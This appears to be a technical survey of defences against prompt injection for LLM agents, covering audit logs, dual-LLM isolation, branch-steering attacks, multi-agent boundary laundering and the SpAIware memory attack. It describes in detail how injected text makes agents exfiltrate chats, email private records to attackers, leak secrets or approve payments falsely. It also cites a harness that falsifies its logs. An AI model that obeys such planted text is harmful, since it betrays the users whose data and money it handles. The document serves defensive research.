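Zhao's proofs assume that the agent and its operator may omit actions but never invent them. This assumption is reasonable for violations, which an operator has little reason to invent, but less reasonable for approvals, so approvals have to come from the authorization server.

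### Hash chains and signatures

Vendors often offer "tamper-proof" logs, which usually means that the log has a hash chain. Each entry *eᵢ* gets a hash computed from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*)

If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. A signature also shows which key holder submitted the entries.

An operator who controls the database and the key can still rewrite the whole chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system with such a log, notes that a full rewrite is detectable only if an outside party holds a copy of the latest hash from before the rewrite. Detecting the deletion of the newest entries also requires an earlier outside copy, because the shortened chain is still valid.

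Even an outside copy does not reveal whether the harness omitted an entry or wrote a false one, since the hashes cover the log as written. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, another coding agent, by adding a hash chain to its log and making aider falsify the log during 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence that the model had not produced in the other 14, and the chain verified every time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

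Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 logs in one place. One language model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The researchers kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded all traffic with the model, every process started and every file changed. They fixed the comparison rules before testing them on logs from three coding agents. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, as well as SWE-agent's missing calls, and flagged no genuine entry in the 84 unaltered logs as false.

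The traffic record alone can be misleading. In another experiment, the harness changed failed test results to "passed" before they reached the model or the log, so the traffic record contained the false results. The process record exposed all 11 changes because it included the test program's exit code.

### Writing the decision and its record together

Gaps can also result from how programmers organize code. If a program decides in one place and logs in another, a programmer may forget the logging step on one route. Code that reconstructs the details later may also record the wrong agent or reason. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, avoid both problems by creating each authorization decision and its record in the same branch of the program. In simplified form:

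```
if policy_allows(call):
    record = log("allowed", call, reason)
    return sign_token(call, record.id)
else:
    log("denied", call, reason)
    return refusal
```

The token is a short-lived permission for a particular agent, action and resource. A separate gateway checks it before forwarding the call to the tool. The signed token contains the record's identifier, so an auditor can trace an executed call back to the decision that allowed it.

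This design assumes that the policy code, the gateway and the signing keys are trustworthy, and that no call can bypass them. It also cannot control an attack that only changes the text of an answer, because that needs no tool call.

The program must also store the record safely before it acts. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested an authorization service that saves each decision to a database before answering and returns an error if it cannot save. The tests covered 13 kinds of failure, including crashes, broken connections and full storage. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the log.

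Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each entry before writing it to disk. Crashing the database in five runs destroyed the entries for 7 decisions that clients had already received. All five hash chains still verified, because the lost entries were the newest. An auditor should therefore check this setting as well as the order of steps in the code.

A log of decisions does not prove which actions were taken. In Shaw's main tests, the service recorded 287 decisions whose answers never reached the client. A client set to refuse without an answer would not have made those calls, but by default the product runs the call and leaves a marker in a separate file. The auditor needs to know which setting the operator used and to check the tool's or gateway's own record to confirm what ran.

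### What HarnessAudit measured

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to examine everything an agent does during a task, because an agent can take forbidden steps and still reach a correct final answer. Its 210 tasks cover finance, online shopping, healthcare, office work, social interaction, daily life, legal compliance and software engineering. Most involve a team of agents with different roles, such as a coordinator and a payments specialist.

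The agents see the task and their tools but not the audit rules. After the run, ordinary code compares the recorded actions with those rules and looks for four types of violation:

- An agent uses a tool that its role forbids or its task does not need.
- An agent uses a permitted tool on the wrong file, customer or other object.
- An agent sends a message to a role it may not contact.
- An agent reveals sensitive information in a message or in the final answer.

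The results are adherence scores from 0 to 1. Each serious violation subtracts 0.30 and each minor one 0.15, down to a minimum of 0:

| Area | Ten main configurations | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of ordinary tools | 0.36–0.85 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Use of tools that access records or files | 0.14–0.71 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Information flow | 0.46–0.74 | Not applicable | 0.58 for content, 0.84 for recipients |

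The last two columns come from a separate comparison of single agents with teams. Agents in a team usually contacted the right colleagues but told them too much.

Four serious violations reduce a score to 0 whether the agent took 5 actions or 500, so a score of 0.39 does not mean that 61% of the actions were violations. An agent also has more chances to lose points in a longer run, which may partly explain the paper's finding that systems that completed more of their tasks scored lower on safety. The scores for tools that access records exclude cases where the agent used a permitted tool on the wrong object, which a language model assesses separately.

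Liu and colleagues aimed to collect evidence from channels that agents cannot manipulate. For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, however, HarnessAudit reads the tool calls from session files that the harness writes. If a harness omitted calls, as SWE-agent did, those files would not show the omission. Outside the software tasks, HarnessAudit also saves the final state of the tools' database. That state is separate evidence of what an agent changed, but it would not show that an agent had read a record without changing it.

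### One request, recorded in full

Useful records of a dual-LLM agent include more than a list of tool calls. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that obeys a hidden instruction to leak a password file and delete a project's history. Its log contains only ordinary-looking tool calls. With the full prompts, an auditor would also see the instruction.

Consider again the request to send Bob a document. Suppose that he asked for the budget, but Carol has changed the notes to name a list of supplier prices, which Bob may also read. A full record could look like this:

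| Entry | Writer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model provider | Call to the privileged model: full prompt, all tool names and descriptions, and the plan it returned |
| 2 | Monitor | Reading the notes: allowed |
| 3 | Notes server | Sent version 14 of the notes to the agent |
| 4 | Model provider | First call to the quarantined model: question and notes in full, empty tool list, answer "Supplier prices" |
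| 5 | Interpreter | Schema check for a file name: passed. Label: came from the notes |
| 6 | Model provider | Second call to the quarantined model: question and notes in full, empty tool list, answer is Bob's address |
| 7 | Interpreter | Schema check for an email address: passed. Label: came from the notes |
| 8 | Monitor | Fetching "Supplier prices": allowed |
| 9 | File store | Sent the file to the agent, with the file's hash |
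| 10 | Monitor | Emailing the file to Bob: allowed. Includes the recipient, file hash, labels, policy version and reason |
| 11 | Mail gateway | Delivered to Bob's address, with the same file hash and the name of the sending program |

Each entry also needs a time and an identifier that links it to the request. The monitor must record refusals too. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an email that an agent sent after a policy check had blocked an earlier version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked around the policy.

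The model provider can keep an independent log because every call to a hosted model passes through its servers. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the researchers' own ledger exactly. If the quarantined model runs on the user's computer, no provider has a copy, so a logging program outside the harness has to record its calls. The agent must also have no other network route, or it could call a second model that neither the provider nor the logging program records.

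The auditor can then test the four claims about the split:

| Claim | Fields to check | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The privileged prompt contains no untrusted text | Full prompts and tool descriptions from every privileged call, including retries | Text that came from neither a trusted source nor an approved fixed-choice answer |
| The quarantined model has no tools | Tool list of every quarantined call | A list that is not empty |
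| The monitor controls every tool call and read | Monitor decisions, matched with the notes server, file store and mail gateway | A server entry without an earlier approval from the monitor |
| The values are fit for their use | Schema checks, labels and independent records, such as the user's address book | A failed check or a conflict with a reliable record |

If the records are complete and independent, the first three rows can confirm the structural claims for this run. The auditor still has to decide which sources to trust. If the operator wrongly lists the notes as trusted, the first check could pass even though their text appears in the privileged prompt.

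All the checks pass in this example, but Bob receives the wrong file. Entries 4 to 11 could be the same if Bob had asked for the supplier prices. The notes server's history might show that Carol changed the name after the meeting, but she could have been correcting a mistake. Only evidence from outside the agent, such as Bob's own account, can establish what he asked for.

Logs also cannot settle other facts about meaning. If the notes contain a hidden instruction, the full prompt shows that the quarantined model received it, but inferred provenance can only estimate whether it changed the answer. If the user had approved the email, the log would show the approval but not what the user understood. Zhao makes the same point about grants.

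Full prompts also contain private data, which the operator may later have to delete. The system in *aiAuthZ* can erase the contents of old entries while keeping their hashes, so the chain still verifies. An auditor can then confirm that a decision took place but, if the prompts were erased, can no longer use them to check whether untrusted text reached the privileged model.

### The duty to keep logs in the EU

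Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they are in use. A 2026 amendment postponed this duty to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Whether the duty applies to an agent depends on its use or the product it belongs to. According to Zhao, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them, so it does not require anything as specific as the record of Bob's document. Technical standards may add detail, but two official logging standards were still awaiting approval in September 2026. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format meant to address the Act's requirements, with a hash chain and mandatory fields for the agent's identity, action, outcome and trust level. Shaw notes that Articles 19 and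 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, so an operator that keeps them only that long may have no logs of an attack discovered later.

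## Steering an agent down an approved branch

In Bob's case, the system carried out the correct steps with a false file name. When an agent operates a computer through its screen, false information can also determine which step comes next.

Computer-use agents usually run a loop called ReAct, in which one model looks at a screenshot, clicks or types something, and looks again. In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues showed that the dual-LLM split can work for these agents, even though the privileged model never sees the screen.

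### Planning for an unseen screen

CaMeL-NOVA extends CaMeL. The privileged model writes the whole plan, including branches for whatever may appear on the screen, before the agent takes a screenshot. A quarantined vision model then answers the questions about the screen that were written into the plan.

Suppose a user asks the agent to approve a supplier's $400 invoice if the goods have arrived, and otherwise to put it on hold. Part of the plan could look like this (simplified):

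```
screen  = describe_screen("delivery status of the order")
arrived = verify_hypothesis(screen, "The goods have arrived")
if arrived == "OK":
    click(find("Approve button for the invoice"))
else:
    click(find("Hold button for the invoice"))
```

The agent observes, verifies and then acts:

1. The vision model describes the screenshot.
2. `verify_hypothesis` gives this description and the plan's prediction to a quarantined language model, which compares them and answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter uses the answer to select a branch.
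3. The vision model finds the button's coordinates, and the interpreter clicks there.

Real plans for screen agents average 213 lines and 40 branches because they must allow for pop-ups, failed clicks and unfamiliar layouts. They are about four times as long as CaMeL's AgentDojo plans and have more than ten times as many branches. About half of the steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses. In screen-agent plans, 9% of branches depend only on values inside the plan, such as loop counters, compared with 79% on AgentDojo. The other screen-agent branches depend on what the agent saw or whether an action worked.

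Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications. They report a 19% improvement for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open vision model, but they compare three attempts with the design to one attempt without it. The model completed 60 of 339 tasks in a single attempt on its own. When it served as the quarantined model in CaMeL-NOVA, it completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three.

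Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, solved 109 tasks alone. With the split, it solved 31 of these on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five. The five-attempt figure assumes that someone can recognize the successful attempt. On a real account, a failed attempt may already have changed something.

### What the plan fixes

CaMeL-NOVA keeps CaMeL's control-flow integrity, so nothing on the screen can add a step or a branch to the plan. This guarantee covers clicks and keystrokes but not their effects. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that a misled vision model can make a planned click land on the wrong button without changing the plan.

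Coordinates can also carry a lot of information. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 2 million positions, so one answer from `find` can carry about 21 bits. A static check like CaMeLoT's could confirm that the plan contains a click, but not what the click will do.

### A false report without an injected instruction

Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks that make the quarantined model report something false, so that the agent follows a harmful branch already in its plan. In the invoice example, the supplier could post a comment on the order page saying that the goods have arrived. If the vision model reports this as the delivery status, `verify_hypothesis` returns OK and the agent approves the invoice.

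The comment contains no instruction, and the agent makes no unplanned call. The log shows a question, a valid answer, the matching branch and a click, just as it would after a real delivery. The harm here comes from the chosen action, whereas Dongol's branching agent leaked a secret through its choice of branch.

Piet and colleagues compare steering an agent down an approved branch to a data-only attack on an ordinary program, in which the attacker changes a value to make the program take a different existing path. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) excludes such attacks from its security goal. Its agent, Baya, calls named website operations instead of clicking, which removes the risk of a misplaced click. Baya resisted every attack in WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, but that result does not show whether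 it resists false content.

How hard it is to steer an agent down a branch depends on the plan. An attacker may need only one false answer to send the agent to another website. Foerster and colleagues did this with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, because most browsing plans include a step for dismissing such notices. They argue that stealing money is harder because the user's task must already include a payment, the agent must be logged in, and the attacker must corrupt at least two answers, such as the recipient and the confirmation button. The invoice example needs only one false answer because the attacker is already the payee.

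As in the hotel example, restricting the answer's type does not prevent the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that sees placeholders instead of untrusted text. Its quarantined model can return only small values such as booleans, but an attacker can still make the agent select the wrong item from a list. The researchers suggest checking all the items and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering, but this would not help with a single delivery status.

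In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this masking design with five recent models. Injected instructions never succeeded, but false data succeeded in 43% to 63% of runs, depending on the model. The exact rates are uncertain because the test had only six false-data scenarios, each run five times per model, but the results do show that newer models remain vulnerable to false data.

### Asking a second model

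Foerster and colleagues first tried to detect false reports with redundant checks. One compares the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure, which may identify an element as an advertisement. Another shows the screenshot and the answer to an independent model.

| Check | Fake cookie notices stopped | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
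| Independent model | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The checks were tested against different versions of the attack, so the table does not show which is better. The rates may also be too high, because some attacks failed when the plan searched for the notice in an unexpected way. Most false alarms involved genuine cookie notices. In a separate attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the vision model choose the wrong link and give a plausible reason for its choice. This attack evaded both checks.

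The checks also raised model costs for the 17 tasks, from $5.40 to $11.57 with the page-structure check and to $18.37 with both.

### STEER-Bench

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) introduced STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks in nine domains, ranging from bank transfers to medication doses. Each attack has a specific harmful outcome, and the test environment records whether the agent's actions produced it.

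The researchers compared two existing designs on the 74 attack configurations that both could run. One was a ReAct agent using UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and the other was CaMeL-NOVA, with GPT-5 as the planner and the same vision model. Attacks succeeded in 67 cases (90.5%) against ReAct and 65 (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA, so isolating the planner made almost no difference.

These rates come from one run per configuration with a small vision model, and might be lower with a stronger one. CaMeL-NOVA also lacks CaMeL's data-flow policies. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL and FIDES can enforce the same restrictions on tool calls as their own defence, COBRA, if someone writes them into the policies.

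The full benchmark has 199 attack configurations. Some use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. The two existing designs do not support MCP. The last column shows how often attacks succeeded against COBRA when the researchers disabled the relevant protection.

| What the attack attempts | Attacks | ReAct | CaMeL-NOVA | COBRA, protection off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
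| Change a value in a permitted request | 26 | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Send a request to the wrong destination | 24 | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| Misuse an MCP tool | 15 | – | – | 67% |
| Move an action between the web and MCP | 72 | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Supply a critical value from untrusted text | 33 | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| Alter an approved site or tool description | 5 | – | – | 80% |
| Add an action outside the plan | 9 | 89% | 89% | 67% |
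| Use permissions from an earlier branch | 10 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Break limits inside nested branches | 5 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Attacks aimed at actions outside the plan succeeded 89% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA, which is surprising because the design is supposed to make such actions impossible. Planned clicks probably landed on the wrong elements and had unplanned effects.

### Limits for each branch

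COBRA accepts that the vision model may be wrong and limits what the agent can do as a result. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model writes a branching plan from the user's request and approved descriptions of websites and tools.
2. Ordinary code lists the plan's actions and branches.
3. The privileged model specifies the websites, operations, tools and values that each branch may use. It still has not seen any content from the run.
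4. During the run, the interpreter activates the current branch's limits. Nested branches inherit limits from the branches around them, and permissions expire when the agent leaves a branch.
5. Two proxies, programs through which the agent's traffic passes, check web requests and MCP calls against these limits.

Checking the web request partly solves the problem with clicks, because the request usually shows what a click does. The web proxy is a modified version of the one in *ceLLMate* (2025), a sandbox for browser agents. The proxy can recognize an operation such as "approve invoice" only if it has a sitemap that describes the website's requests. Without a sitemap, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts.

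Suppose the payment site has a sitemap, and the user has specified the invoice number and the amount. COBRA's checks would then give these results:

| What the supplier causes | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A click opens the supplier's website | Blocked | The site is not on the list |
| The agent approves another invoice | Blocked | The invoice number is different |
| The agent approves $4,000 | Blocked | The amount is different |
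| The agent approves the right invoice before delivery | Allowed | The branch permits this request |
| The agent approves the right invoice twice | Allowed | The proxy does not count requests |

COBRA blocked all 199 attacks, 174 of which succeeded when the relevant protections were off. It retained 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's performance on harmless tasks, but its limits blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless runs.

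Planning without seeing the screen reduces task completion considerably more than the comparison with CaMeL-NOVA suggests. On OSWorld-MCP, a benchmark of 361 desktop tasks, a ReAct agent using Claude Sonnet 5 completed 184 tasks within five attempts. COBRA completed 140 with the same model in both roles.

COBRA can protect an agent without detecting the deception, whereas the redundancy checks must detect it. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice may fool the vision model, but the proxy blocks the attacker's website if it isn't on the list. Redundancy checks could still be useful alongside COBRA because they can sometimes catch a false report that leads to a permitted action.

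### Harm within the limits

Each group of attacks in STEER-Bench tests one of COBRA's protections. The result of zero therefore provides little evidence about false reports that lead to permitted actions, such as approving the right invoice too early. Zingrillo and colleagues state that checking requests does not show whether a branch condition is true.

If a branch permits payments of up to *L* dollars and the agent makes *n* payments, the loss can reach *n* × *L*. The proxy can enforce *L*, but *n* depends on the plan's loops and fallbacks. For example, if a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, a fallback may repeat the payment. The researchers did not test this case.

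A limit can also contain a false value, because COBRA fills some limits with values that the vision model read during the run, after checking only their format. If the model misreads a price as $80 and the limit uses that reading, a request for $80 passes. An inspector should therefore find out which limits use values from the user's request and which depend on the screen. COBRA also cannot check values that never reach the proxy, such as the total price when a checkout request contains only product numbers.

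In a test on WASP without sitemaps, COBRA blocked all five attacks that contacted another website but none of the 14 that misused the permitted website. With sitemaps, it blocked all 19. Two further attacks changed only the meaning of free text in a permitted request, which COBRA cannot check. Its proxies also miss actions that use other channels, such as writing to a local file or sending email through a desktop program.

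### Who writes the limits

The privileged model writes the limits for each task and can get them wrong. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote the correct limits for 30 test cases and compared them with the model's. The model's limits gave the right decisions in 28 cases. One set was too strict, and one allowed an unauthorized operation. With only 30 cases, the true rate of overly permissive limits could be as high as 17%.

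Website owners could publish the sitemaps COBRA needs, but few do. The researchers' tool for generating them covered every necessary operation in 18 of 25 website tasks. The user must approve each sitemap, including its technical descriptions. COBRA cannot limit a field that the sitemap omits.

When a critical value or condition can only come from untrusted content, COBRA is supposed to ask the user before it starts. In the invoice example, it should ask whether the goods have arrived. In tests with missing values, such as a delivery address, it asked in 20 of 22 cases. In a follow-up without attacks, it completed 10 of 11 tasks when a simulated user supplied the value, but none when the user told it to use the address on file. A user who wants the agent to take Bob's address from the meeting notes could face the same refusal. The researchers say the tests do not show whether COBRA can reliably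 handle conditions such as a delivery.

Zverev and colleagues' system, SPIDES, also relies on the user. SPIDES labels parts of web pages and asks for approval when untrusted data may have influenced a consequential action. It blocked every attack in their tests, including those using false data, and needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. However, the tests assumed a user who could always recognize an unsafe request, and a real user might read the same false comment and approve the invoice.

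### Testing without waiting for a successful attack

COBRA's threat model allows an attacker who knows the design, observes the agent's behavior and adapts to it. The experiments use a fixed set of attacks, so they do not test this attacker. Such an attacker could look for tasks where the planner tends to write loose limits, or for harmful actions that the limits permit, but better wording would not get a forbidden request past the proxy.

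In another COBRA experiment, the researchers instructed a ReAct agent to obey malicious text on the screen, so that the results would not depend on the attacks' wording. They then ran 21 attacks that tried to contact unauthorized websites. All 21 succeeded without the proxy, and none succeeded with it.

An inspector could also adapt the test to Dongol's branching agent by replacing the quarantined model's answers with chosen ones. For the invoice, the inspector would use a simulated account, set `arrived` to OK while the goods were still missing, and check the agent's actions against what the user had authorized. CaMeL-NOVA's plans contain an average of 24 branches that depend on model answers. If each had two independent outcomes, there would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million, combinations. Testing them all is impractical, but an inspector can force each branch at least once and concentrate on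 combinations that lead to payments, deletions or messages.

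## Isolation across several agents and sessions

The designs described so far treat the user's request as trusted. But an agent's "user" may be another agent, and its memory may contain text from a web page it read months ago. In both cases, text that one component kept from its privileged model can reach another privileged model as trusted input.

### When one agent is another agent's user

Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which an orchestrator divides the user's request among specialist agents. It calls each specialist as a tool, and the specialist treats the orchestrator as its user.

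In their example, the user wants a summary of all job applicants sent to Julie on Slack. A database agent can run queries, and a notification agent can send emails and Slack messages. All three agents run CaMeL separately, without policies. The orchestrator's plan looks like this in simplified form:

```
records = database_agent("Get all applicant records")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarize these records", records)
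notification_agent(f"Send this to Julie on Slack: {summary}")
```

An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address. The attack then works as follows:

1. The database agent returns the records without showing them to its privileged model.
2. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarizes them, and the hidden instruction survives in the summary.
3. The orchestrator's interpreter inserts the summary into the message for the notification agent.
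4. The notification agent's privileged model reads the whole message as its user's request. It writes a plan that sends the Slack message and also emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

The first two agents use the same plans with and without the attack. Each of the three agents follows a plan based only on its own user's request, so each has control-flow integrity, but the system as a whole does not. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

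The labels are lost at the same boundary, because the notification agent receives plain text and labels it as a user's request. The attacker's address then appears in that agent's plan as a constant, so even a policy that allows emails only to trusted recipients would accept it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organizations, suggests rephrasing agents' messages to disrupt the spread of an attack. In this example, the summary was already a rephrasing, but the instruction still got through.

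Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted content, some user request will cause untrusted text to influence a plan. If the agent with the tool has a specialist below it, the request can make that agent read the content and include it in its next message to the specialist. If the agent with the tool is itself a specialist, the agent above can call it twice and include the first answer in the second call. The proof assumes that the agents can carry out any such combination of calls, so a system limited to a few fixed requests might still be safe.

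Protecting each agent separately stops some attacks. In the OMNI-Leak attack, text in a public database makes the database agent query a private database. The attack has to change the plan of the same agent that reads the text, and CaMeL stopped it in all five trials.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into two parts:

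```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the text in 'summary' to Julie on Slack",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The specialist's privileged model reads only the message. Its plan can fetch a variable by name while it runs, as it would fetch a tool result. The interpreter enforces two rules:

- The message must not depend on any tool's output.
- Variables keep their labels when they pass to another agent.

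The first rule gives the whole system control-flow integrity. The second allows a policy to be applied to data as it passes through several agents, although the experiments did not test any policies.

The first rule is only as reliable as CaMeL's labels, because multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL can still miss the influence of a branch that does not run. An inspector should also test for the other fault that Garby and colleagues found, in which CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted after inserting it into fixed text. The orchestrator in the example built its message this way, so the interpreter would accept the message if multi-CaMeL still has this fault.

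To test the design, the researchers built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each area of AgentDojo among two to four specialists. It has 97 tasks, and they ran 949 attacks for each model and setup:

| Model | Attacks succeeded: no CaMeL | Separate CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Separate CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
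| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

The 0.2% average attack success rate against separate CaMeL corresponds to about nine successes in 4,745 attacks, all through boundary laundering. The benchmark therefore gives little indication of how often multi-CaMeL is needed. The job applicant example is better evidence because it shows exactly how the isolation fails.

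Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the further drop in task completion from separate CaMeL to multi-CaMeL as generally modest. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, the drop averaged 3.2 percentage points. On MultiAgentDojo, however, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about a third fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL than with separate CaMeL.

The completion rates may also overstate how useful the agents were. In one task, the user asks the agents to give Dora and Eve feedback based on their websites. With separate CaMeL, an instruction on the sites made the Slack agent send a malicious link to someone else. With multi-CaMeL, a similar attack failed and the researchers counted the task as completed, but the orchestrator had written the feedback into its plan before any agent opened the sites. It praised Dora's "clean design", although her page contained little more than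 her email address.

Answers passed between agents can also be wrong without an attack. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a specialist agent could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The orchestrator had already set its plan and used the data without detecting the substitution. The labels would still be correct in such a case, because the data did come from the specialist.

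### The memory that outlived the session

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a September 2024 post by security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. A user asks ChatGPT about a web page or document containing hidden instructions, which make ChatGPT save a new instruction in its long-term memory. Later conversations load this memory automatically. From then on, ChatGPT adds an invisible image to its answers, and the image's address carries the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker, as in EchoLeak.

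In May 2024, Rehberger reported that web pages could plant false memories, but OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security problem. He demonstrated the full attack in June. OpenAI's September fix to the app blocked the route through images, but web pages could still write to the memory.

Dongol models the attack as a loop of sessions. The monitor allows image loading at the start of each session and withdraws that permission when the agent reads a web page. It treats loading the memory as part of starting the session and always allows writing to the memory.

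1. In the first session, the agent reads the attacker's page, and the model obeys an instruction to save text in the memory.
2. A new session empties the model's context and allows images again.
3. The agent loads its memory, which puts the attacker's text back into the context.
4. The user types a private message, and the model obeys the saved instruction by loading an image with the message in its address.

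The reference agent never loads an image, so relative security fails. The attack breaks the assumption of fresh sessions, even though the new session empties the context.

Dongol proves that the guarantee holds again if the monitor treats loading the memory as an untrusted read and withdraws the image-loading and memory-writing tools at that point. The proof covers any plan that uses the modeled tools and any injected calls to those two tools, provided that the model does not keep obeying injections forever.

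If every conversation begins by loading the memory, this fix prevents the assistant from ever showing an image from the web or saving a new memory during a conversation. A less restrictive alternative would be to trust the memory but block writes after the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol's model cannot be used to evaluate this option, because its memory contents come from a fixed list of inputs rather than from what the agent saved.

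### SPA and labels on stored values

Labeling each memory is more precise than applying one rule to the whole memory. *SPA* introduces an agent of the same name that labels memories individually. For example, a user might ask the agent on Monday to find an invoice and save its details, then on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". An attacker may have put a hidden instruction or a false account number in the invoice.

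For each request, the privileged model writes one complete plan. The plan can retrieve a stored value, call a tool, query the quarantined model, show something to the user, branch or loop. Ordinary code checks the labels in the whole plan before any tool runs. If the check or a later step fails, the request ends, and the privileged model does not write another plan.

After a successful run, SPA stores each result from a tool or the quarantined model in three parts:

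| Part | Contents for Monday's invoice | Where SPA uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The invoice, including the account number | Only while a plan runs |
| Label | How secret and how trusted the invoice is | In the check before a plan runs |
| Description | What the result represents, its data format and which request produced it | In the privileged model's prompt for later requests |

On Monday, before any tool runs, the privileged model writes the description of what the result represents, so the description cannot contain anything copied from the invoice. On Tuesday, the model uses the description to find the right item and writes a plan to retrieve it. The checker then restores the invoice's original label.

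SPA combines the labels of several values as FIDES does. With *c* for secrecy and *i* for trust, data may flow to a tool if

*c*(data) ≤ *c*(tool) and *i*(data) ≥ *i*(tool),

where *c*(tool) is the most secret data the tool may receive and *i*(tool) is the least trust it requires. The checker also adds the label of a condition to every step in both branches. The four-step leak found in CaMeL is impossible to write in SPA's language, because a plan cannot change a variable after setting it.

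If the payment tool requires trusted data, the checker rejects Tuesday's plan because the account number came from an untrusted invoice. SPA has no way to endorse an untrusted value as trusted, so it also blocks payments for genuine invoices.

The researchers built AgentDojo-MQ by splitting each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests. They ran 949 attacks per setup with GPT-5.4-nano:

| Setup | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks succeeded |
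|---|---|---|
| Privileged model sees stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Privileged model sees only descriptions, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Privileged model sees only descriptions, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The last figure represents two attacks that AgentDojo counted as successes even though SPA had rejected the plan in both cases. The label checks stopped about 45% of runs, mostly because an ordinary task needed untrusted data in a consequential tool call.

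Hiding the stored values made little difference to security in this test, where about three attacks succeeded instead of six. The researchers acknowledge that the test is weak here because its injected instructions were not designed to take effect in a later request. The agent could still reuse the hidden values. With label checks on, later plans retrieved the right item 89.9% of the time when an earlier request had stored it, and 73.4% of the time when items that were never stored are counted as failures.

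Untrusted content can still affect later plans in a small way. SPA stores results only after a successful run. An attacker who makes Monday's request fail, for example by making a tool return malformed data, can therefore determine whether the privileged model finds an invoice on Tuesday.

### What an inspector must add

For a system with several agents, an inspector needs a list of everything that can write to each agent's request, including shared files and message queues as well as direct calls. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only systems in which each specialist has one parent and agents communicate only through calls and answers. If two orchestrators share a specialist that keeps a history of earlier conversations, untrusted data from one orchestrator could reach the other through that history.

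Every message and stored item needs a label, and the label must survive summarizing, merging and copying. *SafeFlow* copies labels along with messages and retrieved items, and a model's explanation cannot remove them. Only an explicit rule can permit an action that the labels would otherwise block. If another company runs the sending agent, the receiver usually cannot verify how that company assigned its labels, so it should treat the message as untrusted unless it has an independent reason not to.

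Testing each agent separately would miss boundary laundering. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing the whole system with one agent deliberately compromised. An inspector could replace the database agent's answer with a harmless marker phrase and search the other agents' privileged prompts for it, as in the earlier check for fresh sessions.

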